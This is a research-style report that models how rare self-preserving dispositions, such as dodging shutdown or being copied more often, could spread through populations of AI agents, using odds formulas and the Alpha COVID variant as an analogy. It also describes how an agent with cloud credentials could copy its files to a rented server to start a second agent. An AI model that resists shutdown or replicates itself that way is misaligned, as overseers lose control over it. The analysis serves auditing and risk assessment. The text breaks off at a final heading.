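# How fast rare self-preserving dispositions could spread through AI populations

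## What has to be copied for a disposition to spread among AI systems?

A self-preserving disposition is a tendency of an AI system to act in ways that make people less likely to shut it down, replace it or alter it, or more likely to copy it. Most of the AI systems this report covers are large language models, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time, or agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies and private users run many of these systems and continually stop some and start others. If a few systems have a self-preserving disposition that makes them even slightly more likely to be kept or copied, their share of the population could grow over time, much as a useful gene spreads through a herd.

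The argument starts with a population of AI systems in which a small initial fraction (p0) are carriers, meaning members that have the disposition and can pass it on when someone copies them. In each turnover period, operators retire some members and fill the empty places. If carriers are retired slightly less often than non-carriers, or copied slightly more often, the odds (carriers divided by non-carriers) grow each period by some proportion s, the relative advantage. With s = 0.05, the odds grow by 5% a period. This growth compounds, so given enough periods the carriers pass half of the population, the point called takeover. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the systems being especially clever.

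The first question is whether AI systems reproduce in the sense the argument requires. Whether self-preservation is an advantage, as the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued, is a separate question.

### The three conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Nothing in these principles is specific to genes or living things, so they can be applied to software. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in April 2026 that software may soon meet them in full, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

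Variation is the condition that people most easily take for granted. A company that serves one model from ten thousand machines has ten thousand identical sets of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Any differences between those machines must come from other sources, such as instructions, stored memories or further training. Selection cannot create these differences. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population in which one lineage already behaves in a way that suits a new environment and another does not. With selection alone, the expected time to adapt grows without limit as the well-suited lineage's initial share approaches zero, and if that share is zero, the population never adapts.

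Although a computer can copy a file exactly, operators often fill an empty place from the developer's standard version instead of copying the member that did well. When they do, a carrier leaves no descendants, however long it lasts. The arithmetic therefore needs both the copied share (f), which is the share of empty places that operators refill by copying running members, and the copying fidelity (h), which is the chance that a copy of a carrier is itself a carrier.

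Unequal reproduction means that operators retire carriers less often than other members, or copy them more often. The disposition itself is being selected for only if it causes this difference. A developer who copies an agent because it writes good code is selecting for good code, and copies any self-preserving tendency in that agent only incidentally.

Even with all three conditions in place, the trait may not spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a problem found by the philosopher Samir Okasha. Some parents with a trait might have many offspring that don't resemble them, while others with the same trait have only a few offspring that do. On average, parents with the trait have more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, yet the population doesn't change. This could easily happen with AI. A firm might make many copies of its most stubborn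 agents but retrain each copy before use, while the only faithful copies come from a part of the business that makes very few. For the trait to spread, the carriers that are copied most must also be the ones whose copies carry the trait.

A disposition can also become common without its carriers multiplying. If members of a population learn and their successors inherit what they learned, the whole population can shift at once. In the version of Lo and Zhao's model with inherited learning, the expected time to adapt stays bounded for any initial share, even zero. Lo and Zhao make the generous assumption that learning always moves behaviour towards whatever the environment rewards. Still, if a developer's training pushed every copy of a model towards self-preservation, p0 and s would be the wrong parameters for describing the change.

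### The things that can be copied

To count carriers, we have to decide what a member of the population is, which is surprisingly awkward for language models. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which of several candidates, if any, might be a mind. The *model* is the abstract function defined by an architecture and its weights. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model. A *virtual instance* is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. A *thread* is a chain of virtual instances that handle the same conversation in turn, for example when a service switches between a standard model and a reasoning model halfway through. A *persona* is the character that the model adopts.

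Selection can act on anything that people can copy and retire, whether or not it has a mind. That rules out hardware. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and that a single chip may be handling many conversations at once, so switching off a machine retires no particular disposition. The remaining candidates, along with a few that matter more to engineers than to philosophers, differ in who copies them and in what else gets copied with them.

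| Unit | Who copies it | What the copy carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The operator, by saving a session and branching it | The weights, the instructions and the whole conversation so far |
| Instruction and memory files | The user, or the agent itself if it has access to a server | Character, rules and stored notes, without the model |
| Persona | Anyone who passes on text that evokes it | A description or a sample of conduct |
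| Fine-tuned variant | Outside developers, or a company's own customers | Altered weights, with no memory of any run |
| Model's weights | The developer; anyone at all if the weights are public | Every tendency that training put there |
| Model release | The developer, by training a successor | Data, methods and sometimes earlier weights, after fresh training and tests |

A running instance is the richest of these. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them at each later step. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, uses 64,000 connections to these stored results to predict the token at position 101. Anyone with the same model and the transcript can recompute the results, so saving the text is enough to branch the session. But most conversations end without being branched, so most instances leave no copies.

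An agent's files are the easiest thing to copy. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became very popular in early 2026, keeps each agent in a folder of text files. One (SOUL.md) holds its character and limits, another (AGENTS.md) its operating rules, and another (MEMORY.md) its long-term notes. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the framework gives the model these files on every turn, and agents can change their own configuration. The files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up a terabyte, about 20 million times as much. An agent with login details for a cloud host could rent a server, install the framework, copy its folder there and start a second agent without copying the model's weights. It would still need to pay for the server or find a free one, and it would need access to a company's model.

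The model is set separately from these files. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, treats the files as the agent's configured identity and finds the model's name and version recorded elsewhere. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) uses this separation in experiments on thirteen agents, changing the character file, the operating rules or the model while holding the rest fixed. The experimenters also barred every agent from rewriting its own character file, to keep its personality from drifting.

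This separation matters because a disposition sits in one layer, and only copies of that layer pass it on. If an agent resists shutdown because of a line in its character file, copying the folder copies the resistance, at least as long as the next model reads the line the same way. If the resistance comes from the weights, every agent that calls that model already has it, whatever its folder contains, so it makes no difference which folder is copied. An estimate of p0 means little unless we know which layer it refers to.

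Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that models contain internal directions corresponding to whole character profiles, and that training a model on narrow data such as insecure code can push it into a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated settings. A short text may therefore be enough to bring out a character that the receiving model can already play. In that case, very little has to be copied, but the result depends heavily on the receiving model.

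Public records show which models many fine-tuned variants (models that someone has trained further for a purpose) descend from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One family starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The base model had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantizations, or compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3 million recorded parent-child links in a dataset of similar size. Some of those links come from merges, where a model has two or more parents and could get a disposition from any of them. Reproduction among open models is therefore very uneven.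 The family trees don't record why developers chose particular parents, and they contain no evidence that self-preservation was the reason.

Copying a model's weights is the most faithful kind of copying, but the problem of variation arises again because every copy has the same disposition. At this level, the differences are between models, and a disposition becomes more common when users switch to the model that has it.

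A new release is the least like a copy, because the developer trains a successor and then retires the old model, perhaps everywhere at once. Such retraining or screening multiplies the carriers' odds by a reset factor, which could be close to zero. Dalla Riva (2026) applies selection to lineages of whole models in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, but only by assuming heredity, variation and selection outright. He also notes that text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones, which is a less obvious channel between generations. How much of a disposition passes to the next generation has to be measured, and it probably differs a lot between developers.

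### Two meanings of "rare"

Suppose testers run an AI system a thousand times and it dodges a shutdown instruction once. The runs may have come from a thousand agents with different files, one of which dodges shutdown whenever it can. The initial fraction of carriers is then 0.001, as the argument requires. But the same result could also come from identical agents that each dodge about once in a thousand runs. In that case, every agent already has a weak form of the disposition, so there are no non-carriers to displace.

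In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage inherits a probability of acting in a certain way. Members that happen to take the successful action have offspring, and their offspring inherit the same probability. When two lineages compete, a lineage's new share is its old share multiplied by its own probability of taking the successful action and divided by the population's average probability. If both lineages have the same probability, their shares don't change. The run that avoided shutdown survived, but its copies still avoid shutdown only once in a thousand runs.

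Variants might differ in how often they dodge, and selection could then favor the higher rate, but only weakly while dodges are rare. Suppose a dodge makes an agent 1.5 times as likely to leave a copy, ordinary agents dodge in one run in 1,000, and a variant dodges in one run in 500. The variant's relative advantage is then about 0.05% per period (own calculation, assuming one run per period and copies that inherit only the rate). A carrier that dodged in every run would have an advantage of about 50%.

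A disposition can also outlast a single run through saved notes. A model on a server normally keeps its weights unchanged from one run to the next, but an agent may write notes that other agents read. For the disposition to be inherited, the one odd run in a thousand must leave its reasoning in a memory file, someone must copy that file into new agents, and those agents must show the same disposition. The saved state is then the carrier, so p0 has to be based on a count of memory files rather than models. The model also keeps producing odd runs, and each can start a new lineage.

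Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a tendency too rare to appear in tests before release could arise in use and spread through shared context. It covers misalignment in general, meaning goals that conflict with what the developers intended, rather than self-preservation specifically. It also describes such spread as quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning. There is some direct evidence that a new agent can continue misaligned behaviour it finds in its context. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes preliminary results in which leading models, placed in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, sometimes continue the bad behaviour. How often they do so is a measure of copying fidelity, and the spread of a disposition by this route depends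 heavily on it.

### Checking whether a deployment can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn questions of this sort into something that an auditor could use. Theirs is a short letter in reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh like the distinction but think that regulators can't do much with it unless someone makes it measurable. They would check a deployment for five properties:

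- **Replication:** the system can copy itself or start new instances on its own.
- **Heritable persistence:** prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools, code or policies last and pass to successors.
- **Variation:** something changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification.
- **Selection pressure:** rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion decide which versions continue.
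- **Environmental access:** the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or the workflows of institutions.

Persistence, variation and selection pressure are Lewontin's conditions in software terms. Replication and access concern whether the system can do its own copying, but a disposition can also spread when people do all the copying, provided they copy from running members. A company that clones its best-performing agents every week, memories included, might fail the replication condition while carriers of the disposition still multiply there. An OpenClaw agent that has a cloud account and can edit its own files could plausibly meet all five conditions.

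Rana and Singh want the makers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment configurations. They also want firm limits, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and on agent variants that nobody can revoke. Their letter has no data, and they don't specify how much persistence or variation would be too much. But an auditor with lineage records could count the copied share directly and measure copying fidelity by testing parents and copies for the disposition.

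## How long does a small advantage take to make a rare trait common?

Suppose that one AI agent in 10,000 is a carrier. Carriers will make up more than half of the population after about 97 turnover periods if their relative advantage is 10%, and after about 926 if it is 1%. Both numbers come from the same formula, and its derivation shows which facts about the population affect the result.

### Multiplying the odds

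In a population of 10,000 agents with 100 carriers, the odds are 100 to 9,900, or about 0.0101. Suppose that over one turnover period each non-carrier leaves one agent on average, counting itself if it is still running and any copies operators made of it, while each carrier leaves 1.05. There are then 105 carriers and still 9,900 non-carriers, so the odds have grown by 5%.

If the hardware has room for only 10,000 agents, operators have to stop five of them. If they choose at random, both groups shrink by the same proportion on average, so the odds stay the same. The odds also stay the same if the company doubles its fleet by copying every agent once. The calculation uses odds rather than head counts because changes that affect both groups by the same proportion cancel out.

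Write w_C for the average number of members that a carrier leaves after one period, and w_N for the number that a non-carrier leaves. Then:

new odds = old odds × (w_C / w_N) = old odds × (1 + s)

After t periods the odds have grown by this factor t times:

odds after t periods = p0/(1 − p0) × (1 + s)^t

To find how long carriers take to reach some share p, set the left side to p/(1 − p), take natural logarithms (ln) and solve for t:

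t = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p0/(1 − p0))] / ln(1 + s)

The numerator is the distance to cover in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and the denominator is the distance covered in each period. At takeover the odds are 1 and the log-odds are zero, so the time to takeover is ln((1 − p0)/p0) / ln(1 + s).

Biologists use the same formula for laboratory populations that they thin out on a schedule. In *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* (2024), two strains of a bacterium that lives inside insect cells compete in a culture. The experimenters split the culture every week, which keeps the number of cells roughly steady. The ratio of the two strains changes by a constant factor each generation, so its logarithm plotted against time should be a straight line.

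The formula assumes that copies of carriers are always carriers, that the population is large enough for luck to average out, and that s stays the same as the trait spreads, though s may change.

### The same result from the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do, has a more general equation for changing shares. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) gives this replicator equation as:

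dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time t. The type's fitness, f_i, here means its growth rate per member. The population's average fitness, f̄, is the sum of each type's fitness multiplied by its share. A type gains share whenever its fitness is above average.

With only carriers and non-carriers, the shares are p and 1 − p, and the average fitness is p f_C + (1 − p) f_N. Subtracting this average from f_C leaves (1 − p)(f_C − f_N), so the equation becomes:

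dp/dt = p(1 − p)(f_C − f_N)

A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. This cancels the factor of p(1 − p) in the growth rate of p, so the log-odds rise at the constant rate f_C − f_N. If we measure time in turnover periods, this rate is ln(1 + s), which matches the odds formula. In game theory the fitnesses usually depend on how common each type is. Holding them fixed gives the older case of constant selection, which the statistician R. A. Fisher had already treated.

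In the replicator equation, a trait's spread depends on the difference between two growth rates. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, found that many laboratory studies had mistakenly used their ratio. Suppose that non-carriers grow by 1% a week and carriers by 2%. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.02/1.01 a week, or about 1%, and takeover from one in 10,000 needs about 935 weeks (own calculation). Using the ratio would set s at 100%, because carriers grow twice as fast, and wrongly predict takeover within about 13 weeks. Chevin also warns against comparing advantages measured per hour with advantages measured per day. We need to know how long a turnover period is to judge how fast a trait with an s of 5% would spread.

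### Periods to takeover

The table shows how many periods carriers need to reach half of the population, rounded to the nearest whole number. The figures are this report's own calculations from the odds formula, assuming constant s, faithful copying and no chance effects.

| Carriers at the start | s = 1% | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 462 | 94 | 48 | 11 | 7 |
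| 1 in 1,000 | 694 | 142 | 72 | 17 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 926 | 189 | 97 | 23 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 1,388 | 283 | 145 | 34 | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 2,083 | 425 | 217 | 51 | 30 |

A trait's initial rarity makes little difference to how long it takes to become common, because the initial fraction, p0, enters the formula only through a logarithm. Carriers that start at one in a million are a hundred times rarer than carriers that start at one in 10,000, but they take only 50% longer. Each tenfold drop in the initial fraction adds about 231 periods at s = 1%, 24 at s = 10% and just over 3 at s = 100%.

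The size of the advantage matters far more. Cutting s from 10% to 1% makes the wait 9.6 times as long. When s is small, the wait is almost inversely proportional to s because ln(1 + s) is very close to s. The effect is weaker for large advantages, so raising s from 10% to 100% shortens the wait by a factor of only about 7. At s = 0 the formula's denominator is zero and carriers never take over.

Odds of one in 10,000 have to double about 13 times to become even, and odds of one in a million about 20 times. With a small advantage s per period, each doubling takes roughly 0.7/s periods.

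So an error in s changes the estimated time to takeover much more than an error in p0. If we assume that one agent in 10,000 is a carrier when the truth is one in 100,000, our estimate is too short by a fifth. If we assume that s is 10% when it is really 1%, our estimate is too short by almost 90%. When carriers start at one in 10,000, halving s from 2% to 1% delays takeover by about 460 periods. If s stayed at 2%, carriers would have to start at about one in 100 million to cause the same delay.

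In the earlier example of agents that dodge shutdown, the variant with an advantage of about 0.05% would need about 18,400 periods to become common from a start of one in 10,000, while the carrier with an advantage of about 50% would need 23 (own calculation).

### Why the share looks flat and then jumps

With s = 10% and a starting share of one in 10,000, carriers reach 1% of the population after 48 periods, 10% after 74, 50% after 97, 90% after 120 and 99% after 145 (own calculation). Carriers therefore make up less than 1% of the population for about half of the time they take to reach 50%.

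Although the advantage, s, stays constant, the carriers' share, p, grows by roughly s × p(1 − p) each period, which is tiny when p is tiny. Carriers gain a thousandth of a percentage point in the first period and 2.4 points a period near the halfway mark, about 2,400 times as much. Someone watching the share would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden rise, which they might wrongly attribute to a recent event, such as a software update.

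On a plot of log-odds against time, the same history is a straight line with slope ln(1 + s), so s is e^slope − 1. Two surveys are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose an auditor finds 0.2% carriers in one survey and 0.5% ten periods later. The log-odds have risen from −6.21 to −5.29, a slope of 0.092 per period, so s is about 9.6%. Although a share of 0.5% and a rise of 0.3 points both look harmless, carriers will be the majority after another 58 periods if nothing changes (own calculation).

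Modellers of drug resistance use this shortcut to save computing time. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* (2020) notes that most of the time in a typical spread passes at low frequencies, where simulations are slow and noisy. It suggests measuring the slope over 10 to 15 malaria generations at fairly high frequencies and extending the line to the rest of the spread. This works only if the advantage doesn't depend on how common the trait is.

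### The Alpha variant in England

The spread of the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus is one of the best-measured cases of a rare type displacing a common one. The population here is made up of infections, and new infections replace old ones as they end. A generation is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes.

The first known case of a new SARS-CoV-2 variant in England came from a sample taken on 20 September 2020. According to Public Health England's *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021), a marker for the variant was in 27.7% of 57,919 cases in the week beginning 1 December, and in 71.5% of 133,925 cases in the week beginning 29 December. The odds of a case having the marker rose from 0.38 to 2.51 in 28 days. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.067 a day, which gives an s of about 60% a week (own calculation).

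A straight line between these two points crosses even odds in the week beginning 15 December. That fits Public Health England's *Investigation of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern in England* (2021), which reports that samples with the marker had predominated since mid-December. Extending the line to the week beginning 7 February gives a share of 97%, and the actual share was 95.0%. Near the top of the curve, a small gap in share is a large gap in odds. The forecast odds were 37 to 1 and the actual odds were 19 to 1, so the spread had slowed.

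Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) made a much more careful estimate in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*. They used a national collection of more than 150,000 virus sequences and modelled the regions of the UK separately. Alpha's growth rate was 0.104 a day higher than that of the previously dominant lineage (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.108). They multiplied this difference by an assumed generation of 5.5 days and took the exponential to get the advantage per generation: e^(0.104 × 5.5) = 1.77. Each Alpha infection therefore caused about 77% more new infections than an infection with the older lineage. The marker data gave a similar slope of 0.109.

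With s = 77% per generation, the odds formula gives about 16 generations, or 89 days, to go from one in 10,000 infections to half of all infections (own calculation). About 86 days passed between the first known case and mid-December. Nobody measured the share in September, so this comparison shows only that the numbers are compatible.

The careful slope is well above the 0.067 from the two national figures. One likely reason is that Alpha was concentrated in one part of the country. London, the South East and the East of England had 87% of the sequenced Alpha cases in Public Health England's January data, but only 39% of all sequenced cases. Pooling regions at different stages of the spread lowers the measured slope. For example, two regions with equal numbers of cases might start at 80% and 5% Alpha. If the log-odds rise by 0.104 a day in both, the shares after 28 days are 99% and 49%.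 The pooled share rises from 42.5% to 74%, a slope of only 0.048 (own calculation). An auditor who pooled the fleets of several AI companies could underestimate s in the same way.

Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) show in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* that a variant that infects a fixed percentage more people per generation gains ground faster in log-odds when the virus is spreading quickly. As transmission fell in England, the slope of Alpha's log-odds fell too, and its rise visibly slowed at a share of around 70%. They estimate Alpha's advantage at 54% per generation (interval 45% to 63%), assuming a generation of 6.5 days. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (2024) also describes changes in selection on variants in British Columbia after new restrictions in March 2021.

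The formula worked well enough for forecasting over shorter periods. *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 dissemination* (2021) found that the odds of the marker in Portugal (including cases where the test detected the gene late) rose by 90% a week. It forecast that the marker's share would rise from 24.7% in the third week of 2021 to up to 68% three weeks later if the rate didn't change. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 three times gives a share of 69%.

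Even with thousands of people tracking Alpha every day, its advantage remained fairly uncertain. *Inferring effects of mutations on SARS-CoV-2 transmission from genomic surveillance data* (Lee, Quadeer and colleagues, 2025) lists published estimates that range from 29% to 90% in different regions. Starting from one in 10,000, a variant would need 36 generations to take over at the low estimate and 14 at the high one (own calculation).

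### What made the advantage measurable

Much of this depended on luck. One of Alpha's mutations, a small deletion, made a widely used test miss one of the virus's genes, so routine testing counted the variant without extra work. When Public Health England compared test results with full sequences, it found that the test had missed the gene in 99.5% of viruses with the deletion and only 0.05% of those without it. But other lineages also had the deletion. In the week beginning 12 October, only 3% of the sequenced viruses with the deletion were Alpha. The figure was 64% three weeks later and at least 96% from the end of November. Until the end of October, anyone estimating Alpha's growth from the missing gene alone would have been counting mostly other lineages.

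An imperfect test can still measure s correctly. Davies and colleagues considered what happens if people with one variant are more likely to get tested. If the two variants grow at the same rate, this raises or lowers the reported share but leaves it constant over time. A constant rate of missed cases shifts the log-odds line up or down without changing its slope. A test that caught only half of the self-preserving agents would still give the right s, as long as it kept catching half. If carriers became better at hiding from the test, the estimate of s would be too low.

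False alarms are worse, at least while carriers are rare. The error rate of 0.05% hardly mattered when Alpha made up a quarter of cases. But if only one member in 10,000 is a carrier, a test with that error rate flags about five non-carriers for every carrier it finds (own calculation), so the measured share barely rises when the true share doubles.

Sample size causes a similar difficulty. Blanquart and colleagues give the variance of a measured log-odds value as about 1/(N p(1 − p)), where N is the number of samples and p is the trait's share. With 58,000 samples and a share of 27.7%, the standard error is about 0.01, and an s of 5% would be detectable within a single period. If the share were one in 10,000, the same sample would contain about six carriers and the standard error would be 0.42. The auditor would then have to wait around 20 periods to distinguish the rise from sampling noise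 (own calculation, using two surveys and a 95% threshold).

Lee and colleagues did better than this with Alpha by estimating the effect of each mutation from data across many regions. Their method detected an advantage when Alpha was only 1–2% of sequences, but underestimated its size at first. When Alpha reached 2%, the method estimated that the mutations new to the variant increased transmission by 11%. By the time officials declared Alpha a variant of concern, the estimate had risen to about 45%.

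A trait can also become more common without having an advantage. A variant that happens to start where people mix more will become more common nationally even if it is no more infectious. Davies and colleagues looked for such differences in phone-location data and contact surveys and found nothing substantial. They also found that Alpha was displacing other lineages in Denmark, Switzerland and the United States, with advantages of 55%, 74% and 59%. *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence* (Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) traced how travel from the London area seeded outbreaks elsewhere, and found that these imports mattered less as local outbreaks grew. *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* (van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) allowed for migration and chance, and found no advantage for the R.1 variant after it spread beyond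 Japan. Similarly, if an AI company with many carriers wins customers because of its prices, carriers become more common overall, although they may have no advantage within each company.

Researchers could measure Alpha's advantage without knowing what produced it. Davies and colleagues fitted five versions of an epidemic model, each with a different explanation for the advantage. Greater infectiousness per contact fitted best, but a longer infectious period also fitted well, and combining all five explanations in one model did not identify which was responsible. For AI systems, the slope of the log-odds would similarly give the total advantage s without showing whether operators retire carriers less often or copy them more often.

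## Does surviving longer compound in the way that copying does?

Surviving longer compounds only if operators copy running agents, because they then have more time to copy the survivor. An agent that avoids retirement keeps its place but is still one agent, while copying an agent makes two, and operators can later copy both. A survival advantage and a copying advantage therefore lead to very different forecasts, even when they produce the same early rise in the log-odds.

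### A population with a fixed number of places

Suppose a company has hardware for a fixed number of agents. Each period, it retires a share d of its ordinary agents and a smaller share, d(1 − a), of carriers, where d is the turnover rate and a is the survival advantage. If d and a are both 10%, it retires 10 of every 100 ordinary agents but only 9 of every 100 carriers.

The company then refills every empty place. It fills the copied share, f, with copies of agents that were running at the start of the period, and the rest with the standard version, which we assume for now is never a carrier. It copies carriers 1 + c times as often as ordinary agents, where c is the copying advantage. As before, we assume perfect copying.

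While carriers are rare, nearly all agents are ordinary, so the company empties about d places per agent in the population and fills f·d of them with copies. An ordinary agent gets f·d copies on average, and a carrier gets f·d(1 + c). One carrier at the start of the period therefore becomes, on average,

1 − d(1 − a) + f·d(1 + c)

carriers at the end. The first part, 1 − d(1 − a), is the chance that the original is still running, and the rest is its copies. Subtracting 1 gives the growth:

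growth per period = d × [a + f(1 + c) − 1]

So carriers spread only if a + f(1 + c) exceeds 1 (own calculation). The number of ordinary agents hardly changes while carriers are rare, so this growth is also the relative advantage s from the odds formula.

The turnover rate multiplies the whole bracket, so it sets how fast carriers spread or die out, but not which of the two happens. A carrier lasts 1/(d(1 − a)) periods on average, and operators copy it f·d(1 + c) times per period. Multiplying these cancels d and gives f(1 + c)/(1 − a) copies over a carrier's lifetime. Carriers spread if that number is above one, just as a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. If the company retires half of its agents each period instead of a tenth, carriers spread or die out five times as fast.

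Halving a carrier's risk of retirement doubles the number of copies it leaves, but only if operators copy running agents.

### Survival without copying

With f = 0, each carrier becomes an average of 1 − d(1 − a) carriers after one period, which is less than one unless a is 100%. If d is 10% and a is 90%, the number of carriers falls by 1% a period, and half are gone after 69 periods. Half of the ordinary agents of the same age would be gone after 7. Even with complete immunity, the carriers would not take over, because their number would stay constant.

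Carriers can still be present permanently if a fraction u of new installations are carriers, perhaps because of something that users write in their instruction files. The carriers' share of running agents then settles where arrivals balance retirements, at u/(1 − a + ua), or roughly u/(1 − a) when u is small. With u = 0.01% and a = 90%, the share is about 0.1% (own calculation), ten times the share among new agents, because carriers last ten times as long as ordinary agents.

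At this u, carriers would pass half of the population only if a were above about 99.99%, which is practically complete immunity. Even with complete immunity, passing half would take about 69,000 periods at d = 10%, because so few of the agents that fill the empty places are carriers (own calculation).

An auditor could easily mistake this kind of growth for compounding. Suppose that carriers start at 0.01% of the population, with the same values of u, a and d. Ten periods later they are at 0.0186%. Their odds have grown by about 6.4% a period, and an auditor who extended the log-odds line would expect takeover after roughly another 140 periods, but the share will level off at 0.1% (own calculation). A third survey would help, because the log-odds line bends downward from the start when carriers accumulate only by lasting longer.

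Survival alone makes carriers the majority in one situation, when nobody refills the empty places. Take a million agents, 100 of them carriers, with d = 10% and a = 90%. The odds grow by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 10% a period, and carriers reach half of the population after 97 periods, as the odds formula predicts. By then only about 74 agents are left, about 38 of them carriers (own calculation), so the carriers' share has grown 5,000-fold while their number has fallen by more than 60%.

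Biologists and philosophers have argued about whether differences in survival alone count as natural selection. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle proposed in 2014 that selection can act through survival among things that neither reproduce nor compete. He was defending a version of the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth regulates the conditions it depends on. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) rejects applying his proposal to a single biosphere but accepts that in a population, members with a trait that helps them last will become a larger share. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process".

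As *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out, the variation in a population can only shrink without replication and new mutations, so survival alone uses up the differences it acts on. In a fleet of AI agents, new carriers of the disposition would have to come from training or users' instructions, and u measures how often they do.

But u might not stay fixed. *From episodes to populations* describes a model in which longer lifetimes compound even though nothing replicates, because new patterns form out of whatever is already present, and long-lived patterns are present more of the time. Something like this could happen if a developer trained its next standard version on text written by running agents. Suppose the share of carriers among new installations is k times their share among running agents. Carriers then spread from rarity if a + k is greater than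 1 (own calculation). This is the earlier condition with k in place of f(1 + c), so the developer is in effect copying the survivors indirectly.

### How much copying is enough

Suppose operators copy some running members, a is 10%, c is 20%, and the standard version is again never a carrier. The condition becomes 0.1 + 1.2f > 1, so carriers spread only if f is above 75%. If operators install the standard version in more than a quarter of the empty places, carriers die out despite both advantages.

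The amount of copying carriers need to spread depends on their advantage. With a 20% copying advantage and no survival advantage, they need f above 83%. With only a survival advantage, a 50% advantage requires f above 50%, and a 90% advantage requires f above 10%. A large survival advantage therefore helps carriers a lot where operators do at least some copying.

Meeting the condition gets carriers started, but it doesn't guarantee that they take over. To see how far they go, we need the equation for any share p, not just a small one. The company retires a share d(1 − ap) of all agents, and carriers get a share p(1 + c)/(1 + cp) of the copies, so:

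new p = p[1 − d(1 − a)] + f·d(1 − ap) × p(1 + c)/(1 + cp)

Setting the new share equal to the old one gives the level at which carriers stop:

final p = [a + f(1 + c) − 1] / [c(1 − a) + a·f(1 + c)]

The turnover rate drops out here too. The table gives some values for a = 10% and c = 20%. The growth rates assume d = 10% (own calculation).

| Copied share (f) | Copies over a carrier's lifetime | Growth per period while rare | Final share of carriers |
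|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | −3.0% | 0% |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.07 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 85% | 1.13 | 1.2% | 43% |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.8% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 1.27 | 2.4% | 82% |
| 100% | 1.33 | 3.0% | 100% |

With f = 90%, carriers level off at 62.5%. We can check this with a fleet of 8,000 agents, 5,000 of them carriers. The company retires 450 carriers and 300 ordinary agents, then fills 75 of the 750 empty places with the standard version and 675 with copies. Because it copies each carrier 1.2 times as often as each ordinary agent, carriers get two-thirds of the copies, or 450, which replaces the carriers it retired. The other 225 copies and the 75 standard versions replace the 300 ordinary agents.

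Clean installations keep arriving however common carriers become. While carriers are rare, a clean installation almost always replaces an ordinary agent, which leaves the number of carriers unchanged, but once carriers are common it often replaces one of them. The relative advantage s therefore shrinks as carriers spread, and reaches zero at their final share. On a log-odds plot, the early part of the line looks just as straight at f = 80% as at f = 100%, even though carriers stop at 22% when f = 80%. Carriers need f above 75% to start spreading and above about 87% to take over.

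Lowering f from 100% to 90% also lengthens the time carriers take to pass half of the population, from about 315 periods to about 580, if they start at one in 10,000 and d = 10% (own calculation).

Copying also matters below the threshold if some new installations are carriers. At f = 70%, each carrier that arrives leaves a line of copies that eventually dies out, and the carriers' share settles at about 5 times u. With no copying, it would settle at about 1.1 times u (own calculation). An auditor can therefore infer little from a small, steady share of carriers about how close a fleet is to the threshold.

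### GPT-4o, a model that lasted longer without spreading

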